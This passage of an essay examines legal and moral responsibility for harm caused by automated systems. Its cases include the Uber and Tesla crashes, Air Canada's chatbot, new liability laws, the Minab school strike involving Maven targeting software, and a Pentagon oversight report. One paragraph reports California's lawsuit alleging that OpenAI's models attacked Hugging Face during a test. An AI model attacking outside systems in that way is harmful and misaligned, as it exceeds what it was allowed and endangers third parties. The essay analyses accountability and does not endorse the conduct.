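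Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly, since she had a working brake, could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, and did something most people would recognise as wrong. But experiments 25 years earlier had shown that people are bad at monitoring a machine that performs consistently, and Uber gave her that job alone, at night, with the backup braking off. Holding her accountable was fair, but it is much harder to defend a result in which she was the only one with a criminal record, when the company's decisions had allowed one person's inattention to cause a death.

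A Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

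In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

McGee had more control over his car than Vasquez had over hers, since he was pressing the accelerator, yet the company in his case owes $243 million. The two outcomes differ largely because civil courts can split responsibility into percentages, while a prosecutor must decide whether to charge each defendant with a crime. Uber also paid Herzberg's family in a private settlement. Elish's warning seems to apply best to criminal and disciplinary proceedings, where there is usually one obvious person to charge and the company's share of the blame is hard to prove.

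### Stopping companies from blaming the machine

Some companies have tried to blame the software itself. A customer sued Air Canada after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement discounts, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

California has since enacted a similar rule, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which in effect rules out the responsibility gap as a defence. The change is limited, because defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. An injured person must still prove their case, and if a hospital and a software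 company blame each other, the law doesn't determine which of them is liable.

The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it was defective. That answers Matthias's original worry quite directly, because a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by what its machine foreseeably learns after it is sold.

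Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, could discourage companies from using AI agents unless they can limit and insure the risk. It would, but a company's failure to find insurance at a reasonable price is also evidence of how risky the agent is.

Public authorities can also act before an injured person sues. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission investigate the makers of general-purpose models. In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, partly over its models' attack on Hugging Face during a test in July. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. No court has ruled on these claims. They concern decisions the company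 made before the test began, so California may not need to show that anyone at OpenAI foresaw or wanted the particular attack. This approach is sensible because the people who set up a test have far more control over its safeguards than over each step a model takes.

### The school at Minab

The hardest recent case is the American attack on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, based on reporting by Drop Site News. Military Times gives at least 168, based on figures from UN and Iranian officials.

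The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound. Most of what outsiders know about the mistake comes from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on more than two dozen unnamed officials. According to NDTV's summary of it, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and markings for children's games. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

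There were later chances to correct this. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers are expected to check old Defense Intelligence Agency targeting data against newer imagery from another agency. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. If that is true, it matters more than anything else in the case, because it would mean that somebody chose to take a risk rather than failed to notice an error.

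Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, and accounts of its role conflict. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that the site had probably come from a list compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the attack. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff had entered the site into the Maven software under its old classification, that it was among the recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff relied too much on the software. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

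These accounts can all be true. No public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a base, and the wrong label predated the war by years. AI more likely contributed by making people feel that a person or a system had already checked. Even that claim relies on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm it.

Failing to check could still break the law. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that targeting systems can flag old data, and that failing to configure them to do so would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. This argument is useful because it shifts the question of responsibility from the last person to approve the target to whoever set up the software. But Maven may not have had such a function at the time, since Palantir reportedly added a check of the underlying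 intelligence only after the attack. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns more broadly that armed forces that habitually use these tools may come to treat civilian deaths as normal, much as NASA came to accept damaged seals.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes by attacking a school in Minab and a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the two attacks killed at least 178 people. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* quotes the mission's finding that American forces attacked the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission also reported that they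 had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the school, without verifying it properly.

The UN mission's evidence for recklessness is uneven. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission inferred from the repeated hits that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile but doesn't show that anyone knew the building was a school. The mission also cited statements in which President Trump and Hegseth dismissed practices meant to protect civilians. Those statements are much stronger evidence of the leaders' priorities than of what the staff who handled this target knew. The bypassed warnings would be better evidence, if investigators could confirm them. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and neither the United States nor Iran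 belongs to the International Criminal Court.

The American government has been slow to answer for the attack. Trump at first said, without evidence, that Iran had done it. A preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and, according to Just Security, traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. By early October the government had announced no compensation for the families. That month, the Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold back the full report until after the elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

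The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. The House deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and a fixed date would be harder to avoid.

Minab is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Analysts knew about the school in 2019, the database's managers could have corrected its label, and the leaders who wanted an overwhelming first day controlled the schedule. It isn't yet a moral crumple zone either, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed a junior officer. So far nobody has had to answer for the harm, for political reasons that have little to do with machines.

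### The inspector general's findings

The Pentagon had a programme for preventing and investigating such deaths. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm contained 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. On 13 May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but had fully completed none by the deadline.

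Some of the trouble began well before the present administration. The plan was meant to make the department accountable, but for most of the time it ran, no one had decided which offices were primarily responsible for carrying out each action. The committee in charge met seven times in two years and did not settle this until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out.

The programme then ended without a formal decision, which makes it difficult to say who ended it. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as though he had. They stopped funding a data platform on track to open in October 2025, stopped holding committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. An official at one combatant command said it had largely shed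 its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. According to Just Security, the findings show that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. The Intercept (2026) quotes a former head of harm assessment at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, who called the report a "whitewash" for understating the damage. The policy chief accepted part of the recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to comply with the law. The inspector general can't compel him to act and listed the recommendations as unresolved.

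These findings help explain why it is hard to establish what happened in other attacks. According to The Intercept, the commander of the Iran war said in May that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and the abandoned data platform could have served that purpose. The findings don't prove that a fully staffed programme would have saved the school.

### Recording each delegation

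Several proposals would make it easier to find out afterwards who authorised what. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties every AI agent to one or more identified legal persons, with machine-readable terms that software checks as the agent acts. They argue that today's technical credentials can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to give it.

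A register would help a hotel or a bank that receives an order from an unknown agent. It would help an injured person less if the agent were registered to a company with no money, so registration should probably come with compulsory insurance, as it does for cars in many countries. People who build agents for fraud won't register them, but a bank could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

For military use, The Cove suggests that after each strike AI recommended, staff record the model, its stated confidence and the evidence used to verify the target. Staff would also flag doubts about the data, for example because an ally had supplied it or someone had recently updated the model. Strikes above a set level of risk would need a second officer's approval. The flag would go on record but would not stop the strike. Minab suggests this is too weak, because the analysts' remarks of 2019 were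 also a kind of flag and stopped nothing. It would be safer to block a target automatically when its newest evidence is older than a fixed limit, and to lift the block only after a named person has looked at a recent image.

At the air base, a useful entry might name the colonel who allowed automatic fire at uncrewed aircraft inside the fence from 1 to 7 March, specify the software version the permission covered, and state that any duty officer could withdraw it. The entry would also cite the latest test results and give how long an operator has to stop a shot. An investigator could then see within minutes whether the gun had fired outside the colonel's permission or the colonel had permitted too much.

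The entry would also name an accountable officer, an idea that Blycha and colleagues take up for defence. Brokers' chief executives already do something similar when they certify their firms' trading controls. Naming an officer makes her pay closer attention and prevents what happened over Iraq in 1994, when everyone could assume that someone else was watching. But if she has no power to refuse, appointing her creates a moral crumple zone. An officer who must sign off on 1,000 targets by morning, with one civilian-harm specialist to help her, is answering for other people's decisions about the deadline and staffing.

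The record should therefore also include those decisions. If a superior shortens the time for review or removes the reviewers, the record should show this under the superior's name, and the accountable officer should be able to add an objection that nobody can delete. Senior people will dislike this, and some will give such orders by telephone, so the officer should be allowed to write down oral instructions herself and be protected when she does.

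Someone outside the organisation must also have access to the records. In the Florida case, Tesla said it could not find important crash data until the victims' expert recovered it from the car's computer. The Pentagon controls the report on its own attack on the school. Sending an inspector general a copy of each record when it is made would make later loss or delay harder, though Just Security notes doubts about how independent the Pentagon's inspector general now is. A court or congressional committee could hold a second copy, under seal if the contents are secret.
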